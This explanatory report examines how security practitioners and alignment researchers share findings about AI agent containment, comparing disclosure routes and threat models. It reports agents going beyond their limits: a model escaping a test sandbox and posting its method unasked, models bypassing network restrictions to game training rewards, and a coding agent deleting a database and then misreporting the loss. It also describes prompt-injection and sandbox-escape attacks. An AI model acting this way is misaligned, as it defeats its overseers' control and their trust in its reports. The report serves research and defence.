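# How findings about AI agent containment spread among security practitioners and alignment researchers

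## The two communities and the routes by which their findings travel

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions such as running code or sending requests over a network. Containment is the set of technical limits meant to keep those actions inside a permitted environment. Two groups study how agents get past these limits. Security practitioners find, fix and respond to flaws in deployed systems. Alignment researchers study whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and what happens when they do not. Both groups often study the same events, but they publish in different places for different readers, and a finding that one group already knows well can surprise the other.

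### One escape and its readers

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a laboratory's report on a model's tests and risks at release. The chapter on alignment describes a behavioural test in which a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to break out of a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher running the evaluation. The model gained broad internet access from a machine that should have reached only a few services, and it emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several public but hard-to-find websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic added in a footnote that the model had not shown it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or any internal company system, so the episode did not amount to a full escape.

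A finding like this could reach readers in at least five ways. If the flaw lay in publicly available software, the maker could give it a CVE record, a numbered entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which administrators consult when deciding what to patch. An outsider who found the flaw could report it under a bug bounty, a programme in which a vendor pays for reports within a stated scope; at first only the vendor's staff would read the report. A tester could present the episode at Black Hat, a yearly conference for security professionals. A laboratory could describe it in a system card, as Anthropic did, for customers, journalists and alignment researchers. Anyone could write it up on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal discussion of alignment.

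The Mythos escape reached several of these readerships. A LessWrong post, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, reproduced the system card's passage on the escape with its footnotes. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, filed the card beside press stories. The opening of one story describes a model that went online "without authorisation" but omits the simulated user's instruction. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy institute, took up the case in late April in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which counts the escape among the model's reckless and unauthorised actions. CoSAI (2026), an industry consortium on AI security, retold the sandwich story to persuade practitioners to treat an agent as an insider threat. "Insider" here describes the agent's access and skill and implies nothing about its intent.

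CVE records suited containment findings less well. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) state that issuers should not assign CVE IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available. That would exclude flaws in a laboratory's private test rig, but not flaws in a public component inside it.

### The basic terms

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes the agent loop. A wrapper program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either an answer or a structured request to use a tool. The wrapper runs the tool, returns the result to the model without notifying the user, and repeats this until the model has what it needs. For example, an agent asked to arrange a meeting with Alice and Bob calls one tool to check when they are free and another to send the invitation.

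A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment in which an agent's code runs, such as the test machine in the Mythos case, which could reach only a short list of services. *Containment* includes the sandbox and the network filters and permissions around it, such as an operating-system rule that lets a coding agent write only in one project folder. Not everything an agent does wrong is a containment failure. CoSAI describes an Australian consumer agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while trying to book a gym class. A stronger sandbox would not have stopped the agent, because it used access that it legitimately had.

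*Prompt injection* means placing text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions that direct a user's email agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

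*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims or uses methods its developers did not intend, which can happen without an outside attacker. For example, when a researcher asked an earlier version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, it also ended every other user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful.

*Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Anthropic found that during training, Mythos Preview occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that shortened its assigned task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

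Anthropic also reported that the technique in those training episodes matched the one in the sandbox escape its testers had requested. The technique therefore counted as reward hacking in training and as a dangerous capability in testing. A security practitioner would probably have logged the underlying weakness as a vulnerability and moved on to fixing it.

Other terms also lack settled meanings. Rescorla records a convention that assigns misbehaviour under non-malicious input to AI safety and misbehaviour under malicious input to AI security. He calls the line blurry because a user may push a system past its limits without knowing they exist, and because both kinds of failure come from the same unpredictability. The Frontier Model Forum uses "misaligned agent actions" for both harm that follows from prompt injection and an agent's own errors, a broader sense than is usual among alignment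 researchers. Models can also attempt prompt injection themselves. In fewer than ten cases, an earlier version of Mythos Preview tried it on a language-model judge that kept rejecting its work.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but attributes the first term to safety engineers and the second to security professionals. Someone who searches a database for only one of these terms could miss the other group's entries on the same problem.

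### Who belongs to each group

Security practitioners work in software companies' product-security teams, consultancies, start-ups and national response centres, or independently as bug bounty hunters. Some of them regard agent escapes as familiar. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) includes interviews with two such practitioners at Black Hat. Snehal Antani, who runs the security firm Horizon3.ai, said his team's first breakouts were in 2019. He described a prototype that logged in to a device on his co-founder's home network, got past a misconfigured firewall and began scanning other systems. Evan Peña of the start-up Armadin described an agent in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest to find hidden data called the flag. The agent reasoned that the flag might be reachable on the system behind its virtual machine, so it tried to break out.

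Antani dismissed the laboratories' warnings as "fear-mongering". His example only partly supports him, because a language model is unlikely to have been driving the prototype in 2019. Peña's example is closer, and an alignment researcher would recognise it as reward hacking. Peña treated it as an engineering problem and responded with guardrails, added context and rules of engagement. Axios cites no earlier publication of either episode. If there was none, alignment researchers had no way to learn of them before August 2026.

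Alignment researchers work mostly in AI laboratories, non-profits such as the evaluation group METR, and universities. They study how models behave in training, in constructed tests and in monitored use.

Some groups belong to both communities, and laboratory security teams are the clearest example. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours while a team from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen assessments. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys, and it refused. Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour only later, in monitored internal use, because short tests rarely reproduce long working sessions.

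Evidence from security testing has also changed a judgement about alignment. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test both how well models hack and how they behave when nobody has asked them to hack. University groups in machine-learning security publish at both security and machine-learning conferences. *FLARE-AI* has a mixed group of authors, including university researchers, staff of Google and the AI platform Hugging Face, and members of CERT, the vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including laboratories and bounty platforms.

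Such contact has not made security institutions well known among AI researchers. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers knew less than software security experts about CERT, CISA (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and MITRE, the non-profit that acts as secretariat of the CVE Program. Many researchers who had found flaws in AI systems did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

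### The routes compared

The CVE route has the most explicit rules. Only organisations authorised as numbering authorities may issue a CVE record. They include vendors, open-source projects, research groups, national response teams and bounty providers. Anyone may ask for a record, and the authority whose scope fits best, usually the vendor, has the right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, have another authority number it within a further 72 hours. An authority must not base its decision solely on the fact that the product uses AI. If it cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards issuing a number.

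MITRE is one of the issuers of last resort. Before publishing a record, it checks, as far as practical, whether there is reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists and whether the essential details are public. This check is less demanding than reproducing the attack.

One flaw can spread by several routes. In April 2026 the US standards agency NIST (2026) listed a CVE record for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sandbox mishandled file links and let code write outside the permitted folder. According to the advisory in GitLab's database, a user of HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, reported the flaw, and exploiting it reliably required prompt injection. Practitioners thus received a bounty report, a CVE record and an advisory about a weakness that alignment researchers would classify as a containment problem.

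Another report about the same product went differently. According to SecurityWeek, a researcher named Guan used Anthropic's bounty programme to report a flaw in the filter that controlled which internet addresses sandboxed code could reach. The flaw had been there since October 2025, and Anthropic removed it in an April release, around the time of the report. Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate, which normally means that the vendor already has the flaw on file, so two people had probably found it separately and only Anthropic knew of both discoveries. The public learned of the flaw because Guan was annoyed and spoke out, objecting that the company had neither assigned a CVE number nor mentioned the problem in its release notes.

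The table sets these two routes beside the other six. The times are typical ones.

| Route | Who may publish | Who checks | How long it takes | What the author gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | An authorised issuer, often the vendor; anyone may request a record | The issuer, with a supervising body above it | At most 72 hours after the issuer discloses the flaw, often following weeks or months of private repair | A permanent reference number and often public credit |
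| Bug bounty report | Anyone who accepts the programme's terms; publication usually needs the vendor's consent | The vendor's or platform's triage staff | Days for a first reply; publication may never come | Money for the first valid report, and standing on the platform |
| Company blog | The company's own staff | Colleagues, lawyers and press officers | Hours to weeks | Customers, reputation and control of the wording |
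| Security conference | Speakers whose proposals the organisers accept | A review board, which usually judges a proposal | Several months from proposal to talk | A professional audience, press coverage and work |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Any author whose paper passes review | Anonymous researchers in the field | About half a year at large machine-learning conferences, longer after a rejection | Citations and academic posts |
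| arXiv preprint | Registered authors; newcomers may need an endorsement | Moderators, who check subject and form but not correctness | Days | An early public date and quick citations |
| System card | The laboratory that built the model | Its own staff, sometimes with invited outside testers | Usually out with the model, on a date the laboratory picks | A public basis for its release decision |
| Forum post | Any account holder | Moderators for newcomers, then readers through votes and comments | Minutes to days | Fast criticism and standing in the community |

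Rewards influence what people write down. A bounty goes to the first person to find a flaw in a named product, so it gives nobody a reason to publish a general account of how agents behave. Academic reviewers look for novelty and evidence, and a practitioner's story about a prototype on a home network offers little evidence. The story would be welcome on a forum, but Antani and his customers have no particular reason to post it there.

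The company responsible for a flaw controls much of how findings about it spread. It gets the first chance to issue a CVE record, it runs the bounty program, and it alone writes the system card. If a vendor stays silent about a public flaw, the CVE rules provide a way to get a record issued without it. System cards have no comparable procedure, so if Anthropic had left out the Mythos escape, no outsider could have required the company to include it.

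Reports also tend to stay with the organisation that receives them. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that eight coordinate with other organisations, nine allow public disclosure and three accept anonymous reports. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness, so the finder has to notify each company separately.

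### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. The most recent official account is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the agency wrote with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It recommends roughly the following process.

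1. The vendor publishes a disclosure policy. The policy sets out which systems outsiders may test, what they must not do (copy data or disrupt services, for example) and what a report must contain. It should also promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow it in good faith.
2. The researcher finds a flaw, exploits it only as far as needed to confirm it, and reports it through the private channel that the policy names.
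3. The vendor acknowledges the report within a set time, such as two to three business days. Dedicated staff should handle it, because customer-support staff may overlook it or disclose it by accident.
4. Those staff judge how serious the flaw is and how soon it needs a fix.
5. Engineers write the fix, look for other flaws of the same class, and let the researcher check that the repair works.
6. During this time both sides keep quiet under an embargo, whose length they can renegotiate. The agencies warn that "long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk", since attackers may find the flaw independently and every extra participant may leak it.
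7. The vendor obtains a CVE number and publishes the record, along with a free advisory that tells customers what to do and preferably credits the finder.

If the vendor lacks the staff for this, a national response team or another intermediary can take over much of it. The guidance is voluntary and, as TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* points out, sets no single deadline for every flaw. In the European Union, manufacturers of covered products will have to maintain a disclosure policy from 11 December 2027.

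The procedure suits a flaw with one owner and one repair. The Claude Code file-link flaw had both, and Anthropic could send the fix to users automatically. The procedure is harder to apply to a model's habit of working around obstacles. Retraining may make the habit rarer without removing it, as Anthropic reported of the final Mythos Preview, and competitors' models may share it. When a laboratory discovers the habit in its own model, the finder and the vendor are the same company, so steps 2 and 3 don't apply and no outsider negotiates an embargo.

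### Traces of a finding that has spread

Several kinds of evidence help show how findings pass between the two groups. A threat model states who or what might cause harm, by what means, to what, and under which assumptions. Each group's written threat models show what its members prepare for, but not where they got the idea. Surveys, joint authorship and conference programmes show whether members of the two groups meet. Tracing a single idea from its first statement to general use can reveal a delay or a second, independent discovery. Bounty and disclosure policies show which findings a company will accept.

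CVE records and research papers about the same sandboxes are the best place to look for duplicated work because both are dated. Coverage of the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, shows how different channels treat one event. Incidents that first appeared in laboratory documents show how much practitioners take from papers written mainly for other readers.

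## The threat models each community writes down

In their threat models, security practitioners catalogue attacks on deployed agents. Alignment researchers write about harm that comes from the models themselves, mostly in expert reviews and in the safety frameworks that laboratories use to decide whether to release a model. Both groups recommend many of the same remedies. They differ most over whether the threat involves an attacker and what would prove that a danger is real.

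### Three security documents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes short lists of common software flaws, which many developers use as checklists. OWASP (2025) worked with more than 100 experts and practitioners on a list for agents, released in December 2025. Its ten entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives a named case for six of the ten. The case for unexpected code execution had no victim, as it was a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security.

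Most of the list's entries depend on an attacker. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, gives an example for each of the ten entries, and eight involve someone hostile, such as a stranger whose email carries hidden instructions. In the cascading failure example, a defensive agent raises a false alarm, because of either a planted message or its own mistake, and other agents shut systems down in response. Only the rogue agent example has no attacker. It is a 2025 case in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

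In the slides, a rogue agent is one that has become "misaligned or compromised", so a single entry covers both an agent that goes wrong by itself and one that an outsider has taken over. Sotiropoulos also plays down talk of deception, attributing such behaviour to optimisation. He cites an OpenAI paper on how training that rewards giving an answer makes invented answers more common. An alignment researcher could accept that explanation and still worry, because behaviour that training rewards can recur without any malice.

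MITRE, the CVE Program's secretariat, also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the ways adversaries attack AI systems. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics (the attacker's goal at a given stage) and techniques (how the attacker pursues it). According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version held 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies, five of them banks, has contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Agents are one of the project's main subjects.

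Even an agent's independence appears in ATLAS as something an attacker can exploit. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) describes how MITRE staff mapped incidents involving OpenClaw to adversary techniques and looked for the techniques attackers most depend on. A catalogue built this way has no natural entry for an agent that leaves its sandbox without anyone prompting it.

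The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to covering both kinds of trouble. Its June 2026 brief names prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools as the three main attack vectors. It also mentions agents that carry out a harmless request in a way the user did not intend, and suggests that the same controls may help with this problem.

The brief separates the parts of an agent by how predictably they fail. The model and the harness (the software that manages its prompts, memory and tools) fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The execution environment suits fixed rules that no text can override. An injected instruction that achieves little inside a tight sandbox could leak data from an agent with wide file access and stored passwords. The Forum therefore advises developers not to rely on detecting injections. It also repeats a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, who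 calls private data, untrusted content and outside communication a "lethal trifecta" when one agent has all three. Meta's version lets an agent have two of the three without human approval, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

### The alignment documents

The *International AI Safety Report* is an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty governments. Its 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It classes loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, as a malfunction. It also notes that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which makes test results harder to trust.

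Laboratory frameworks are narrower and use thresholds. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe a model with enough situational awareness and stealth to get around basic oversight. The first remedy they propose is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. Its separate research list includes undermining safeguards and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly in a test). Both frameworks also include an ordinary security threat model, in which thieves try to steal the model's weights.

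In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) list "controllable autonomy" among the problems of AI safety. They give the example of an agent that learns to prevent its own shutdown, and they call such risks speculative and futuristic. Mythos Preview's network bypasses in training have since provided a modest real example.

### Six elements side by side

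The table condenses each document to the same six elements. The last row marks where the documents agree.

| Document | Adversary | Asset | Assumed capability | What counts as failure | What counts as proof | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list | Outsiders; in one entry, the agent | Company data, credentials and workflows | Attacker can place text or tools where the agent will find them | Agent leaks, deletes or approves something it should not | An incident or a working demonstration | Narrow permissions, sandboxing, approval, logs |
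| MITRE ATLAS | Outsiders | AI-enabled systems and what they connect to | Techniques with at least research evidence | Attacker reaches a goal | Graded, from research result to real attack | Mitigations for each technique; rehearsed attacks |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Outsiders; also agents that misread a request | Private data and connected systems | Whatever the agent's tools and permissions allow | Consequential action outside the intended scope | No fixed standard; calls for shared benchmarks | Fixed limits, then detectors and human approval |
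| *International AI Safety Report* | Misusers; also AI systems themselves | People, society and human control | Present models and likely successors | Serious harm, up to loss of control | Published research that experts have weighed | Testing, monitoring, several layers of safeguards |
| Laboratory frameworks | Misusers, thieves and the laboratory's own model | Public safety, human control, model weights | A threshold that tests are meant to detect | Model passes a threshold without adequate safeguards | Test results plus an argument about safeguards | Stronger safeguards before release; monitoring |
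| **Agreement** | Partial | Little | Partial: access matters to all | Partial: action beyond what people authorised | Little | Substantial |

The proof column matters most for whether a finding can pass between the groups. ATLAS grades its techniques by evidence. "Feasible" means that researchers have made a technique work, and the higher grades, "demonstrated" and "realized", lead up to use by real attackers. One success is enough for an entry. A laboratory usually wants to know how often a behaviour occurs, under what conditions, and whether safeguards would catch it. The result may be a judgement, such as Anthropic's raised estimate of misalignment risk. No single demonstration could establish that judgement, and it doesn't identify anything an administrator could patch.

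The groups also stop work at different points. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) contrasts safety, where work can stop once society tolerates the remaining risk, with security against an adaptive adversary, where there is no such point and the system's owner has to choose what risk to accept. A laboratory that publishes a low escape rate may think it has answered the question, while a practitioner may read the same figure as confirmation that escape is possible.

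### Where safety ends and security begins

Part of the difficulty is terminology. Qi and colleagues start by distinguishing the fields by what each protects. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security work tries to protect the system from hostile outsiders. Khlaaf (2023) makes the same distinction in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*.

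Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two fields by intent, with safety dealing with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with the example of sending a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals damage from random noise. But an attacker can alter the message and recompute the checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against deliberate changes.

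Containment fits both schemes awkwardly. A sandbox is a security tool, but it protects the surroundings from the system inside it. It serves safety under Qi and colleagues' definition, even when an attacker has taken over the agent. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, it serves security during an injection attack and safety when the agent makes a mistake on its own.

Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, which many AI researchers treat as nearly the same. She considers alignment with human intentions a system requirement, meaning a statement of what the system should do. Safety concerns the harm that may follow even when a system meets its requirements. The Mythos sandbox escape illustrates her point. The model was following instructions when it broke out and went beyond them only when it posted the method, so a test that checked only for obedience would have passed the breakout,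 which was the most alarming part.

Other authors treat one field as part of the other. Qi and colleagues cite Hendrycks and colleagues, who place many security problems within AI safety, and Thacker, who makes AI security the larger category. Lin and colleagues cite the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in which safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". There is a good case for nesting the fields, because victims suffer the same harm whatever caused it and a safety measure is worth little if an attacker can switch it off, as Qi's and Lin's groups both accept. Khlaaf also partly supports nesting, since she allows that a threat may count as a kind of hazard.

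The objections in both papers are mainly practical. Qi and colleagues argue that when one word covers both safety and security, the less familiar of the two gets left out. They searched Meta's report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. A word count is weak evidence, because a report can discuss attacks without using the word. Their example from medicine is better. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices, although makers already worked under a safety framework. Lin and colleagues accept the umbrella term for public discussion but want to keep the distinction in research and regulation, where the two kinds of failure need different tools.

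Company documents add further meanings of "safety". The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes alignment with human values in its definition. NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) gives bias, hallucination and unsafe content as its examples of safety problems. A practitioner who learned the word from NVIDIA would probably not expect a paper on "agent safety" to describe sandbox escapes.

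### Whether there is an attacker

One position holds that the threat models differ because only security has an opponent, and that they ought to differ. Qi and colleagues put the difference in mathematical terms. Reducing accidents is usually a problem of minimising average harm, while security is a contest with someone who looks for the worst case:

$$\text{accidents: } \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)] \qquad\qquad \text{attacks: } \min_{\theta}\ \max_{a \in A}\ L(\theta, a)$$

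θ is the design the defender chooses, and L is the resulting harm. In the accident problem, x is an ordinary situation drawn from D, the distribution of situations the system will meet, and the defender lowers the average harm. In the attack problem, a is an attack from A, the set of attacks available to the adversary, who picks the most harmful one.

A failure that happens by chance once in a million uses adds only a millionth of its harm to the average harm per use. But an attacker who controls the route to that failure can make it happen every time, as Qi and colleagues point out. Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide to attacks, and security researchers tend to reject a defence after a single successful bypass. They would be right to treat Mythos Preview's rare network bypasses as evidence of a security hole, but anyone predicting how the model will behave for ordinary users needs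 to know how rare those bypasses were.

Applying the attacker's standard to everything also has drawbacks. Training a model to resist deliberately misleading inputs can lower its accuracy on normal ones, so a system that is harder to attack may be less safe in daily use. Qi and colleagues also cite work by Hendrycks and Dietterich in which a defence that this standard would reject, because attackers had already beaten it, still gave substantial protection against ordinary image corruption.

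### The dispute over "security mindset"

Alignment writers have long discussed this disagreement under the name "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system could fail or how someone could make it fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that builders of advanced AI need this habit. In his account, security mindset means reducing the number of assumptions a safety claim depends on, whereas "ordinary paranoia" means blocking each attack one happens to think of.

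Critics such as the researcher Quintin Pope reply that this habit fits machine learning poorly. Computer security is hard because an intelligent opponent searches for the weak point, and ordinary training has no such opponent. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to improve its score, does not study the developers or plan around their precautions. In their view, people who borrow suspicion from security come to expect sabotage from a process that mostly produces statistical errors, which more data and testing can reduce.

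The reply is right about training as a procedure, but training can find a gap without thinking about it. Even without an opponent, it strengthens any reward hacking that raises the score, and it may strengthen the next trick after developers repair the scoring. The reply also barely addresses the finished agent, which can reason about its surroundings and look for a way out, as Evan Peña's agent did in the capture-the-flag exercise.

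People disagree partly because they are thinking about different things. Averages are a reasonable guide for choosing training data, but someone building a sandbox for a capable agent should ask what the agent could find if it looked, while remembering that most agents usually don't look.

### The model as the untrusted party

A second position starts from that sandbox, but the people who build it refuse to assume that the model is on their side. They treat the model as the missing attacker. The defender sets the limits, the model may take any action those limits permit, and the defender must guard against the most harmful one. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, has appealed to security practitioners to help contain models that their own developers cannot trust. Much of the work is familiar to them, since engineers were thinking about how to confine untrusted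 programs decades before language models existed.

Recent security writing supports this position. Sotiropoulos, like CoSAI, compares agents to insider threats, and the Frontier Model Forum's definition of that term includes unintentional harm. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, as Help Net Security reports it, concludes from the Replit deletion that separate safety and security teams no longer make sense for agents acting on live data. In that incident, the assistant deleted data despite explicit instructions to change nothing, invented thousands of records, and falsely reported that the data could not be restored. No attacker was involved, but one could have used the same excessive permissions through prompt injection.

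The insider analogy is convincing for permissions, network limits and logs, but weaker for what happens inside the model. A laboratory can test a model's behaviour a thousand times and retrain the model, which a company cannot do with an employee. But a monitor built from the same model as the agent may share many of its weaknesses, while two employees seldom share every weakness.

An agent that nobody trusts with files, credentials or a network connection can do little work, and the Forum acknowledges that tighter limits reduce usefulness. So developers end up deciding how much to trust the model, and for that they need the behavioural evidence that alignment researchers collect.

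### Misuse or misalignment

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, goes further and argues that the distinction between misuse and misalignment isn't very useful. His argument is strong for agents. If an assistant reads a hostile web page and emails a customer list to a stranger, an outsider has misused it, but it has also acted on someone else's aims instead of its user's, which an alignment researcher could fairly call misaligned. In the slides, Sotiropoulos describes the result of a memory-poisoning attack as "persistent misalignment", so he treats misalignment as an effect of the attack.

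*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of the requirements in agent benchmarks, concludes that the same constraint can count as a safety or a security requirement, depending on the source of risk the reader has in mind. The rule "Never delete customer records without approval" guards against both confused and hijacked agents. If an agent breaks it, a log may record the deletion but not whether the agent was confused or hijacked. Competing interpretations of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face depend partly on the distinction between safety and security.

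Ngo's point largely holds for building the sandbox, but it mostly doesn't hold for the investigation after a failure, when the distinction helps people decide what to repair and whom to blame. Removing a hostile web page won't fix an agent that deletes data unprompted, and retraining the agent won't stop the page's owner from trying again elsewhere. Liability may differ as well. Qi and colleagues suggest that under US law a company with no safeguards could be liable for a model's harmful failure, but if users deliberately broke through safeguards that met the best current practice, a court might find that this broke the link between the company and the harm.

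### One coding agent, two threat models

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that machine-learning and security experts write threat models for agents together. It warns that a threat model written without both groups may be too abstract to act on or too narrow to account for changing threats. An example shows what each group would contribute. Suppose a company lets a coding agent fix bugs on a build machine. The agent can read the source code and install packages (ready-made software) from a public registry.

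A security practitioner would begin with an attacker outside the company who publishes a harmful package or takes over a trusted one. The assets to protect are the source code, any passwords on the machine, and the customers who will run the finished product. The practitioner assumes that the agent is trying to help its user but is easy to fool. Failure means that the hostile code runs, even once, where it can reach something valuable. Either a real case or a demonstration with a harmless stand-in package would count as proof.

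In one real case, Help Net Security reports, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a component of many agent frameworks, stayed on the main Python registry for three hours in March 2026, and nearly 47,000 downloads took place in that time. The attacker was an automated agent that needed no human direction after its launch.

An alignment researcher would assume that every package is genuine and ask what the agent might do when the task goes badly. If the tests keep failing and no permitted package helps, the agent might install a forbidden one, choose a package that makes the tests pass without fixing the bug, or leave the installation out of its report. The researcher would consider the agent's own capabilities, including whether it can tell when someone is testing it. Even a harmless installation would count as a failure if the agent understood that it was breaking a rule. To prove a failure,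 the researcher would need to run the task many times, report how often the agent broke the rule, and repeat the runs with the rule worded more plainly to rule out a misunderstanding.

The two write-ups would lead to these recommendations.

| Defence | Security threat model | Alignment threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without valuable passwords | Yes | Yes |
| Network access to the registry only | Yes | Yes |
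| Human approval for each new package | Yes | Yes |
| Logs that the agent cannot alter | Yes | Yes |
| Signed packages and fixed version numbers | Yes | No |
| Directory of vetted packages | Yes | Partly, since it also narrows the agent's choices |
| Scoring that rewards a real repair, not just passing tests | No | Yes |
| Comparison of behaviour in obvious tests and in realistic work | No | Yes |
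| Retraining if the agent keeps breaking the rule | No | Yes |

The shared defences all limit what the agent can reach or record what it did. They fit the principle that TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* calls "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. The defences that only one group would suggest do not replace each other. A valid signature shows that a package came from its publisher, but it does not stop an agent from installing a genuine package for a bad reason. Better scoring may make the agent more honest about its repairs, but an honest agent can still install a poisoned package.

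Both communities use human approval as a defence, but they can expect the approver to check different things. Practitioners want the person approving a package to check who published it and whether it has changed recently. Alignment researchers want that person to also ask why the agent requested it, without relying on the agent's own explanation. OWASP's entry on human trust also covers confident but false explanations, though it usually attributes them to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum adds that users may approve such requests without reading them, which would make the safeguard largely ineffective under both threat models.

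### Whether anyone works by these documents

A published threat model is evidence of what its writers thought worth preparing for, but it does not show that engineers use it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present Microsoft's and NVIDIA's references to OWASP's earlier agent guidance as a sign of uptake. They also report that the web-hosting company GoDaddy put OWASP's proposed naming service for agents into production. A deployed service is better evidence of uptake than a reference, but it does not show that GoDaddy's engineers consult the list of threats.

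The few figures on practice suggest a wide gap. According to Sotiropoulos's slides, 24% of current generative AI projects are being secured. Help Net Security cites IBM data in which only 37% of organisations had a policy for detecting AI tools that staff use without approval. Neither figure measures threat modelling, and a company could do badly on both even if one of its teams followed OWASP's list exactly.

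There is more public evidence of how laboratories apply their frameworks, because system cards report some of the tests the frameworks require. Outside readers still cannot tell whether a framework changed a decision or staff used it to document one they had already made. Design reviews would be better evidence, as would records of permissions tightened after a threat-modelling session or releases delayed by a failed test, but companies rarely publish any of these. Survey answers are somewhat closer to practice, although respondents may name threats they have read about rather than those they plan for.

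## Surveys, co-authorship and conference programmes

Researchers have interviewed practitioners about attacks on machine learning and mapped co-authorship in AI safety, but nobody appears to have measured how often security practitioners and alignment researchers work together. Some of the main figures in these studies look less striking when compared with what chance alone would produce. Conference programmes are the closest thing to direct evidence. They show few people who speak to both groups, although the speaker lists are short.

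### What practitioners have told interviewers

The early studies, done before agents were common, dealt with image classifiers, fraud detectors and similar models. In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations about adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs and training data that make a model misbehave. Staff at 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

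Kathrin Grosse and colleagues followed with several studies between 2022 and 2024. In a survey of 139 practitioners, they found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security affected how people perceived the threats. They later asked 271 practitioners how their companies used AI and compared the answers with the attacks that academics study most. All of those attacks could apply in practice, but academics often assumed the attacker had information that an outsider would rarely have, which gave practitioners some reason to find the academic literature remote.

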